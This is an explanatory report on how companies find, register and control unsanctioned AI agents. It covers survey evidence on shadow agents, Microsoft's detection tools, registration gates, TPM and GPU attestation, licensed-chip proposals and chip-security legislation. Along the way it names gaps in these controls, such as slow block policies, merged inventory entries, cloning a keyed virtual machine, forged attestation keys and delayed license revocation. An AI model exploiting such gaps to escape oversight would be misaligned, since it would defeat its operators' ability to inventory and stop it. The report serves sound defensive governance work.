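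A coding agent on a managed laptop presents a different problem because it often works under the employee's login. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Defender security software, local agents run with the user's permissions and can use the device's files, tools and services. Roval AI's *Shadow agents* notes that a company's login system therefore shows a user with normal access, but doesn't show that an agent is using that access 200 times an hour.

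The company could require a separate identity for each agent, but nothing makes an unregistered agent use one. The company can also ask the employee to confirm each payment or deletion on a phone, which an agent on the laptop can't do alone. In an emergency, an operator can disable the employee's login. This also stops the employee from working, and the agent can still change files on the laptop until someone ends its process.

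### How common unsanctioned use is

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell products for managing agents, or from surveys those companies paid for. Microsoft, citing a 2025 survey, reports that 29 percent of employees use unsanctioned AI agents for work. According to Clubic's *Vous utilisez l'IA au boulot ?*, the survey questioned 1,700 data security professionals. But in *AI agents go mainstream, but most firms lack proper oversight*, Shivam writes that 29 percent of employees "admit" to the practice.

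If Clubic is right about who answered, the 29 percent is weak evidence about employees in general. It would then be either the share of security professionals who use such agents themselves or their estimate for everyone else. Security professionals are an unusual group of employees, and their estimate would be a guess about behaviour that people tend to hide.

Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs, makes much larger claims. Its chief executive says in CIO Dive (2026) that over 3 million agents operate within corporations. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* reports that the polling firm Opinion Matters conducted the company's survey in December 2025, questioning 750 technology executives and managers (500 in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom) at firms with at least 250 employees.

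By June, the total had more than doubled to 7,239,650 agents in the two countries, according to a new Gravitee survey of 750 executives reported in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026). Of these, 2,445,553 were "fully autonomous", which Gravitee defines as able to decide and act without approval.

The total works out to about 9,650 agents for each of the 750 respondents, which seems far too many for most firms. Gravitee presumably scaled up the answers to cover all large firms in both countries. A few very high guesses could then add millions of agents to the total, so reporting it to seven digits gives a false impression of precision. Respondents also can't count agents they don't know about.

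Shadow AI Watch, a website about unsanctioned AI, presents another Gravitee figure as 14.4 percent of agents going live with full approval. But a survey of executives could also produce such a number by asking whether all of a firm's agents had full approval. A firm that had fully approved 99 of its 100 agents would then count among the other 85.6 percent. The figure doesn't show on either reading that 85.6 percent of agents had no approval, because some may have had partial approval.

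A figure of 37 agents per enterprise is also attributed to Microsoft, but it does not appear in Microsoft's May announcement of Agent 365, and its original source has not been found. The figure can't be used as evidence because the sample and the question asked are unknown.

*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, reports that 82 percent of organizations had discovered, within the past year, at least one agent or workflow that their security or IT teams didn't know about. Because one unknown workflow is enough to count, the figure suggests that incomplete registers are common but doesn't measure how much they leave out.

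In a separate survey for the alliance, commissioned by the identity-software company Strata, only 21 percent of organizations kept a real-time registry or inventory of their agents, and another 32 percent had records that were not in real time. Roval AI cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent of organizations suspected, or had evidence, that employees used prohibited public AI tools. That figure combines suspicion with evidence, and it includes organizations where employees only asked a chatbot to edit a paragraph.

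None of these is an academic or official survey. Together they make it likely that many companies have some unsanctioned agents, but a particular company can't work out from them how many it has. A company would learn more by asking its own employees, anonymously, which agents they had run in the past month and on whose computers. Even then, employees might not report agents that a vendor had added to a service they already used.

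### Microsoft's list of unsanctioned agents

Microsoft offers one of the more detailed examples of how a company can look for and restrict these agents. Its Microsoft 365 admin center, where administrators manage a company's accounts and software, has a preview page called Shadow AI that covers only agents the company doesn't manage. A separate page covers all agents.

For each kind of agent, an administrator can see when someone first used it, its most recent activity, and how many devices and users have it. If the company also uses Microsoft's network service, the administrator can see how many requests the agent made, how many addresses it contacted, and how much data it sent.

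In August, a Microsoft (2026) page listed seven agents that the company could detect, including ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop and Ollama Desktop (a program for running models locally). Microsoft could block only one of them, OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own computers. An earlier version of the page covered only OpenClaw, so Microsoft has expanded detection but not blocking.

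Blocking works only on Windows devices enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's device management service. When an administrator blocks OpenClaw, Intune sends a policy to those devices. According to the earlier version of the documentation, the policy blocks "common ways" of running the agent and takes between 15 minutes and eight hours to apply. An agent that sends one email a minute could send 480 in eight hours, so an operator also needs a faster method for emergencies.

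The detections on the page come from Defender. Its documentation lists more than 20 supported tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. An agent that an analyst wrote in Python isn't on the list. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026), an independent analyst's report, describes the range of agents that Defender helps protect as "narrow but important".

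The documentation states several other limits.

- Discovery covers only devices that the company has enrolled in Defender, so a personal laptop normally doesn't appear.
- The devices must run Windows, although a Microsoft community post claims coverage of macOS too. A company with Macs should test this with a harmless agent.
- Discovery does not include alerts, so someone has to look at the list or search it.
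- It does not work in sovereign and national clouds, the separate versions of Microsoft's services that some governments use.

Defender also combines all copies of an agent with the same user, device and type into one inventory entry, which can mislead an operator. If an engineer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory shows a single agent. That may be enough to find the laptop, but an operator who takes the entry to mean one session could close one and leave the other 14 running.

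Agent 365 can partly make up for these gaps. Its network controls can limit agents on employees' devices to approved websites, which may stop an agent from sending data elsewhere, but they can't stop a locally run model from working on local files. Agent 365 can also copy lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's AI platforms, in a preview that Microsoft announced in May. But a customer has to connect each cloud account first, and it can't connect a private account it doesn't know about.

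### Whether strict gates push agents outside

People used unapproved software and services at work, a practice known as shadow IT, long before they had agents. One objection to register-before-run is that a strict gate could encourage this practice and make the register less complete. An employee who has to wait three weeks for approval may open a private account and have an agent running in ten minutes. The company then has no record of the agent and no direct way to stop it.

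Suppose a company has 100 agents on managed machines, 30 of them without records. When it installs a gate, the owners of 20 unrecorded agents register them, and the owners of the other 10 move theirs to personal laptops. The number of unrecorded agents falls from 30 to 10, but those 10 are now harder to find and stop. The company then adds a three-week review for every change to an agent, and the owners of 25 of the 90 registered agents move theirs off managed machines too. Now 35 agents have no record, five more than before the gate.

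Developers who move their agents to unmanaged computers or unsanctioned services stop sending requests to the gate, so its log would show fewer refusals. This would look like progress, because refusals also fall when developers learn to register. The company can tell the difference by contacting developers whose requests the gate refused and who never tried again.

There is little direct evidence that strict gates push agents onto unmanaged computers or into unsanctioned services. DataRobot's *Shadow agents* argues that teams create workarounds when the official route feels slower than the unofficial one. This is plausible and agrees with Astrix's complaint about reviews that take weeks, but both are opinions from companies that sell an alternative. Comparing teams that wait a day for registration with teams that wait three weeks would give better evidence. The comparison would still need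 care, because teams that handle sensitive data may face longer reviews and also follow rules more closely.

However, much of the unsanctioned use may occur at companies with no strict gate for employees to avoid, since only 47 percent of organizations in Microsoft's survey reported security controls specific to generative AI. The published figures don't show whether unsanctioned use is more common at companies without such controls.

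Many unsanctioned agents also appear without anyone trying to evade a rule. Roval AI lists four sources: developers' side projects with personal keys, AI features that staff turn on in purchased services, tools that departments buy on company cards, and agents that vendors bundle into existing contracts. Slow reviews might explain the side projects and some of the purchases, but not an agent that a vendor added to a two-year-old contract. A faster registration form wouldn't put that agent on record.

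The usual reply to the objection is to make registration quick and easy. A gate can refuse every agent without a record even if the record requires very little information. If a five-minute form gives the developer a working model key and a test environment, registering is easier than paying for a private subscription. The full review can come later, and DataRobot recommends clear thresholds for when a prototype needs one.

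The form still has to collect the basic contents of a record, or the entries will be useless in an emergency. Employees should also feel safe using it. Someone who has run an unapproved agent for six months may fear punishment for admitting it, so the company could offer a month in which anyone can register an existing agent without penalty.

This reply works only for people who avoid the gate because of the delay or because they fear punishment. Someone who wants to use a model the company has banned, or whose manager has forbidden the agent, expects a refusal however short the form is. For those agents, the company has to rely on its controls over data and logins.

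## Hardware attestation of registered workloads

A company that runs its own AI model can encrypt the model's weights and give the key only to machines that prove which software they have started. The proof is a hardware attestation, a statement signed by a chip that identifies the firmware and software it has loaded. This works even on a rented server in another firm's building, if the server has suitable chips and the agent needs something the company can withhold. Some researchers want to go further and build chips that compute only with a license.

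### How a computer records what it starts

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys and registers. The TPM records how the computer started, a process called measured boot.

1. The first firmware to run, which the manufacturer makes difficult to alter, computes a hash of the next piece of firmware and sends it to the TPM.
2. Each program does the same for the program it is about to start, up to the operating system.
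3. The TPM combines these hashes in its registers.
4. When someone asks for proof, the TPM signs the register values with a key it never releases. MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity* calls the signed values a quote.
5. A verifier compares the values with those that approved software would produce.

TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* gives the formula for the third step, in which `||` joins two values end to end:

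```
new value = HASH(old value || HASH(data))
```

Adding a hash is the only way to change a register while the computer is running. A malicious program can add more hashes once it starts, but it can't erase the one recorded just before it started. Changing a single file, or loading two files in a different order, gives a different final value. The computer keeps a log of the individual hashes, so the verifier can work out which file changed.

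Measured boot doesn't block anything by itself. A computer with altered firmware can still start, and nobody learns of the alteration until someone checks the quote. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, though, a machine receives credentials only after its boot log passes a check, according to the company's *Measured boot and host attestation*. If the log fails, Azure blocks the machine's communications, and the machine can't run customers' workloads until staff have investigated.

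### Who checks the attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in an attestation check. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

| Role | Task | Who might do it for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed measurements | The server that runs the agent |
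| Endorser | Vouches for the chip and its signing key | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected hashes | The manufacturer for firmware, and the company's register for its own software |
| Verifier | Compares the measurements with the expected hashes | A service run by the manufacturer or the company |
| Relying party | Decides what to allow | The server that holds the decryption key |

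An attacker could save a good attestation and present it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the attester includes it in what it signs. The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed measurements may date from the last restart. Birkholz and colleagues also note that a machine's state can change immediately after it attests.

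A valid attestation also doesn't show who owns the machine. A company that doesn't want every healthy laptop from a manufacturer on its network needs its own list of permitted devices as well as the manufacturer's endorsement.

### What each chip attests

A TPM mainly attests the firmware, the boot settings and the operating system. It covers programs that start later only if the operating system keeps measuring them.

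AI models usually run on accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own firmware. NVIDIA's Hopper generation introduced confidential computing for GPUs, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, explain. Confidential computing isolates a workload's code and data even from the machine's owner. NVIDIA lists what its GPUs measure: firmware, hardware settings, the state of the chip at startup and during operation, and low-level code that the driver loads. The list does not include the customer's model, prompts or agents. It doesn't cover the whole driver either, according to an answer on NVIDIA's forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

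The server's main processor has to attest the rest. Intel and AMD sell processors that can isolate a virtual machine and measure its software. Intel describes a combined check in which its own service verifies the virtual machine and NVIDIA's service verifies the GPU.

Large models need several GPUs. In April, Ansari (2026) reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that confidential computing did not yet support workloads spread across more than one. That now seems out of date, at least for attestation, because NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* includes examples of attesting several Hopper or Blackwell GPUs together.

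### Releasing a key to a registered environment

Suppose the company has trained its own model for the invoice agent and runs it on a rented server. The weights are stored encrypted on the server's disk. Record 0417 contains the hash of the approved virtual machine image, which includes the agent's harness and the program that runs the model. The record also lists the permitted GPU firmware.

1. The virtual machine starts, and the processor measures its image.
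2. The virtual machine asks the company's key server for the key to the weights, and the key server replies with a nonce.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign their measurements together with the nonce.
4. The verifiers check both statements. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that the results for the GPU include whether the measurements match and whether the nonce is the right one.
5. The key server compares the image's hash with record 0417 and confirms that the record is still valid.
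6. It logs the release, then sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts the agent.

If a developer changes the harness without registering the new image, the hash no longer matches and the key server withholds the key. Someone who copies the disk gets only encrypted weights. Companies can build this with existing products. NVIDIA documents a setup in which a program named Trustee releases secrets to workloads that pass attestation, under rules the customer writes.

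The company can then be fairly confident that these weights run only in the approved environment, as long as nobody has an unencrypted copy. If it had downloaded a public model, an analyst could download the same model and run it anywhere.

The check gives much less information about agents. If the approved image contained only the model, 200 agents could send it requests and the key server would log only one key release. Including the harness in the image ties the release to the invoice agent but not to the text the agent reads later, which signed provenance doesn't cover either. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that verified hardware is not enough to govern agents, and that agents also need to prove what they are able to do.

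Somebody could also start the same image 50 times. The key server would receive 50 requests, so it can give each copy its own record before releasing the key. They might avoid this step by copying a virtual machine that already has the key. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a framework, TALOS, that prevents such cloning by tying each running copy to a unique identifier.

Withdrawing record 0417 stops the key server from releasing the key again, but the running virtual machine already has the key, so the operator still has to shut that machine down.

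### Three strengths of control

| Design | What a machine can do without attesting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation on request | Everything, though its absence may be noticeable | In products |
| Keys or credentials withheld | Anything that doesn't need them | In products |
| Chip that requires a license | Little or nothing | Circuit designs and policy proposals |

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, which became generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026), offers attestation on request. It lists a customer's GPUs across data centres and checks the integrity of their firmware. It can't disable a GPU, which Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, attributes to concerns about manufacturer-controlled kill switches. It therefore gives operators an inventory of only the chips that have the software.

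Azure's host check and the key server are stronger because they withhold keys. An unregistered agent can still run on the same hardware with another model and other credentials, so the coverage condition holds only for agents that need the company's keys.

A chip that refused unlicensed work would avoid this limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that such chips could prevent prohibited work even in an undeclared data centre. The same would apply to unmanaged compute.

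### Proposals for licensed chips

Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks each control an essential part of a chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and a signed license tops it up. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100, or less than 0.5 percent.

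Another proposal puts a supervising processor and the AI chip in one tamper-resistant enclosure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes these modules, called FlexHEGs, as conceptual. The processor could check more complicated rules than a usage allowance, but all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through it, and nobody has published how this would affect speed.

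In a third proposal, a chip whose license expires drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. A model response that takes 10 seconds at full speed would then take about 17 minutes. The slowdown would make training a large model impractical, but an agent could still send a harmful email.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) connects licensing to agents already in use. Its license specifies a model, a budget, a time window and a policy, and the chip can check it without a network connection. A company could issue these licenses only for registered agents. But if the company withdraws a 24-hour license, an offline chip can't receive the update, so the agent might keep running for up to a day. Shorter licenses involve the same trade-off as shorter leases.

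The budget must also be in units the hardware can count, such as calculations, tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), running time or tool calls. One agent could use a budget of a million tokens, or a thousand agents could share it. The chip also can't distinguish tokens used to summarize a contract from tokens used to threaten a customer.

A chip that required records only for agents would first have to recognize which workloads are agents. Ansari cites classifiers that distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, but only when users cooperate. Distinguishing an agent from other uses of the same model would probably be harder, since the calculations can be identical. As with pods, it would be simpler to require a record for everything that runs.

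Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms. Most of those ready for use rely on monitoring or administration, such as cloud billing records and physical inspections. Off-switches in chips and tamper-resistant counters still need research, and Ansari quotes an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have no working prototypes.

### Legislation on chip security

The US Congress is considering a narrower requirement. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion to prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. Neither article mentions requiring chips to check which agents they run.

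The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, which could lead to stronger controls later. By November, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports, citing unnamed people, that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final package, which Congress still had to pass.

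A chip can show roughly where it is by signing a nonce and returning it quickly. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari thinks this could soon be done in software.

On 30 November, NVIDIA said that cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to supply location data through its Fleet Intelligence software. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't explain how audits would check locations. It adds that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, since a customer can rent it from another country.

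### An IETF draft on agent identity

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide register that ties an agent's identity to a physical device. At the two strongest levels, each identity needs its own TPM or security token, so creating a thousand identities would require a thousand devices. Weaker levels accept virtual machines or software alone. The proposal is one person's draft, which the IETF has not endorsed.

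A server could run 200 agents behind one TPM, so having one device per identity doesn't ensure one device per agent. The draft also deliberately gives nobody the power to revoke an identity. This protects agents and their owners from an abusive registry, but it makes the register unsuitable for stopping agents.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can add new security circuits to chips already sold. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the necessary hardware, then another four years for it to spread widely. A company can act sooner by releasing keys only to machines that can already attest, though old accelerators could still run unrecorded agents. Hopper GPUs can attest, although according to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence offers cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and newer chips.

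**Physical attacks.** Trusted hardware has repeatedly had flaws, and someone with physical access has more ways to exploit them. In TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, academic researchers recovered attestation keys from up-to-date server processors. An attacker with such a key could forge the proof that a key server relies on. A company can reduce the risk by accepting only specific machines in locked facilities and rejecting any whose keys may have leaked. These measures are reasonable for a company's own servers but work poorly for export controls, where the chip's owner may be the attacker. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, and inspecting it for signs of tampering, because perfect resistance is unrealistic.

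The verifier trusts a chip because its manufacturer vouches for it, so someone who compromised the factory's keys could forge attestations. NVIDIA also supplies the expected values and checks the results through its own verification service. If the key server can't reach that service, new copies of the agent may be unable to start. NVIDIA's local verifier reduces this dependence, but its users must still trust the chip and its keys. Open designs for the security processor would let outsiders inspect its logic, but not confirm that every factory followed them.

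**Privacy.** Attestations can identify a machine and reveal outdated firmware, which helps an attacker choose a target. NVIDIA says it collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity when customers use its service. Some methods let a machine prove that it belongs to an approved group without identifying itself. A company planning to shut down a machine needs to know which one it is, so the company could keep the machine's identity in its own register and share only the anonymous proof with outsiders.

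**Misuse by whoever runs the register.** A company that withholds keys from its own agents gains little new power, but a government or manufacturer that licensed every accelerator could disable other people's work. Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote disabling. Some proposals would divide control of licenses among several governments. If all five of the governments involved had to approve each renewal, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. If only three of the five had to approve, stopping the chips would take three refusals, which protects against one hostile government but could delay an emergency shutdown.
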